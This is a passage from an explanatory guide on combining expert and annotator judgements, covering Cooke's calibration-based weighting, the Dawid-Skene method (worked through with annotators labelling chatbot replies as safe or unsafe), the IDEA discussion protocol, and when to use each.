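The example supports Cooke's objection, but it also shows how much one answer can change the weights. Calibration scores are just as sensitive. With ten questions, an expert gets the highest possible score, 0.83, if 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four intervals, in that order. Moving one value from the third interval to the first lowers the score to 0.31, and moving a second lowers it to 0.05. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* (Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the model typically uses between eight and fifteen questions. With so few, luck can easily decide which expert dominates. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that weights based on few questions vary a lot, which is one reason they use 80% of the questions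 to set the weights.

The answers to calibration questions can also share a cause. Calleo describes a study that asked for the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight world regions in 2016. An expert who failed to foresee one global surge could miss on all eight and look badly calibrated. In three social-science studies with related questions, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones.

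The cutoff may add to the instability. In Calleo's simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, it left almost all the weight on one or two people. On new questions, the errors of the combined judgements ranged from 6% smaller to 1% larger than with equal weighting. Without a cutoff, they were 16% to 19% smaller than with equal weighting. Colson and Cooke found that the cutoff improved results, but they compared the two versions on the same questions used to choose it. An evaluator with only about ten questions would probably do better to give poor performers less weight than to exclude them.

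Cooke co-wrote several of the studies that favour performance weighting, and the main held-out test still uses the model's own formula. However, performance weighting also did better on another measure, how close the median was to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 62 studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer than the equally weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions.

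### The Dawid-Skene method

Cooke's model needs an answer key for at least some questions. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no answer key. It alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each annotator's error rates, using each estimate to update the other.

Suppose three annotators, Ada, Bo and Cy, label the same ten chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. They all agree on three replies. On the other seven, Ada is outvoted once, Bo three times and Cy three times. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that safe and unsafe replies are equally common and that each annotator is as accurate on safe replies as on unsafe ones.

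1. Treat the majority label as correct. Ada then has an accuracy of 90%, and Bo and Cy each have 70%.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each label. On one reply, Ada said "unsafe" and the others said "safe". If it is unsafe, Ada was right and the others wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is safe, the probability of these answers is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The chance that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.081/(0.081 + 0.049) ≈ 62%, and the method overrules the majority.
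3. Recalculate the accuracies, counting each possible label according to its probability. Ada stays at about 90%, but Bo and Cy fall to 63%.

A second round raises the estimated chance that the reply is unsafe to 75%, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. The method gives Ada's judgements more weight because Bo and Cy each agree with her on six replies but with each other on only four. Here it would eventually treat Ada as always right. Ten replies are too few to justify that, so real projects need many more items.

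The full version estimates how common each label is and separate error rates for each true label. Separate rates matter when, for example, an annotator catches every unsafe reply but also flags many safe ones.

The method assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose five annotators check 100 comments for attacks, and 20 of the comments are attacks in local slang. Three annotators don't know the slang and call all 20 harmless, while the other two recognise them. All five label the other 80 correctly. The method starts from the majority label, which is wrong for all 20 attacks, so it first estimates the accuracy of the three uninformed annotators at 100% and that of the two informed ones at 80%. Even if it capped accuracy at 99%, it would put the odds that a slang attack is harmless at about 60,000 to 1. A simple vote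 would also give the wrong label, but the three-to-two split would show that the annotators disagreed.

Adding some known answers may not be enough. If the evaluator knew the correct labels for ten of the 20 slang attacks, all five annotators would start with an accuracy of 90%, and the simple version would still choose the label given by the three on the other ten, at odds of 9 to 1. The evaluator needs to notice that the same people keep disagreeing in the same way, and then have someone who knows the slang check a sample of the comments they disagree on. If the split instead reflects a real difference of opinion, there may be no single correct label.

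### The IDEA protocol

Experts can also improve one another's judgements before anyone combines them. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming and colleagues used for the reef forecasts, people answer privately, compare and discuss their answers, and then answer privately again.

In that study, participants saw a graph of their group's first estimates, without names. They sent comments to a facilitator, who circulated them by email for ten days. Participants looked for evidence and cleared up misunderstandings but did not have to agree. Their second answers were private, so nobody had to defend an earlier position or give in to a senior colleague. The researchers averaged the second answers with equal weights.

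Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess. Overall accuracy improved for 36 of those 44 and got worse for eight. People changed a median of only three answers out of 13, so Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink.

The effect on group averages was smaller. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two less accurate. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time, so the typical group gained from a few large corrections rather than steady improvement. The groups' ranges were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

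It is unclear how much of this came from discussion, because the study had no group that answered twice without discussion, and rechecking alone can help, as it did for Cooper. Elsewhere, discussion improved accuracy in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues but did not raise agreement overall among the safety researchers in *TASTE*.

A facilitator should plan for some participants to drop out. About a quarter of the reef participants left after the first round, and including their original answers made the group averages slightly worse. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group.

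### Choosing a method

For labels with a definite answer, a majority vote is a sensible default. The Dawid-Skene method is worth using when annotators differ a lot in accuracy and many of them have labelled the same items. The evaluator should still compare the method's results with an answer key for a sample of items, including some that annotators disagreed on. If a test has shown that one annotator is far more accurate than the rest, that person's label may be better than any vote.

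For quantities, such as how long a task takes or how likely a model is to pass a test, the IDEA protocol with equal weights is a good starting point. Hanea and Nane note that equal weights often do well when only a best estimate matters, and that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty. But performance weights need at least about ten calibration questions that closely resemble the real ones. If the evaluator can write only five, or has to borrow them from another subject, equal weights are safer.

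Open-ended judgements, such as which safety proposal deserves funding, rarely have the known answers that Cooke's model requires. An evaluator could apply the Dawid-Skene method to experts' choices between proposals, but it would give more weight to those who share the most common taste. Private ratings before and after a discussion suit these questions better, especially if experts write down their reasons. The evaluator can then report the average rating and how much the experts still disagree, and check whether the dissenters noticed something the others missed.
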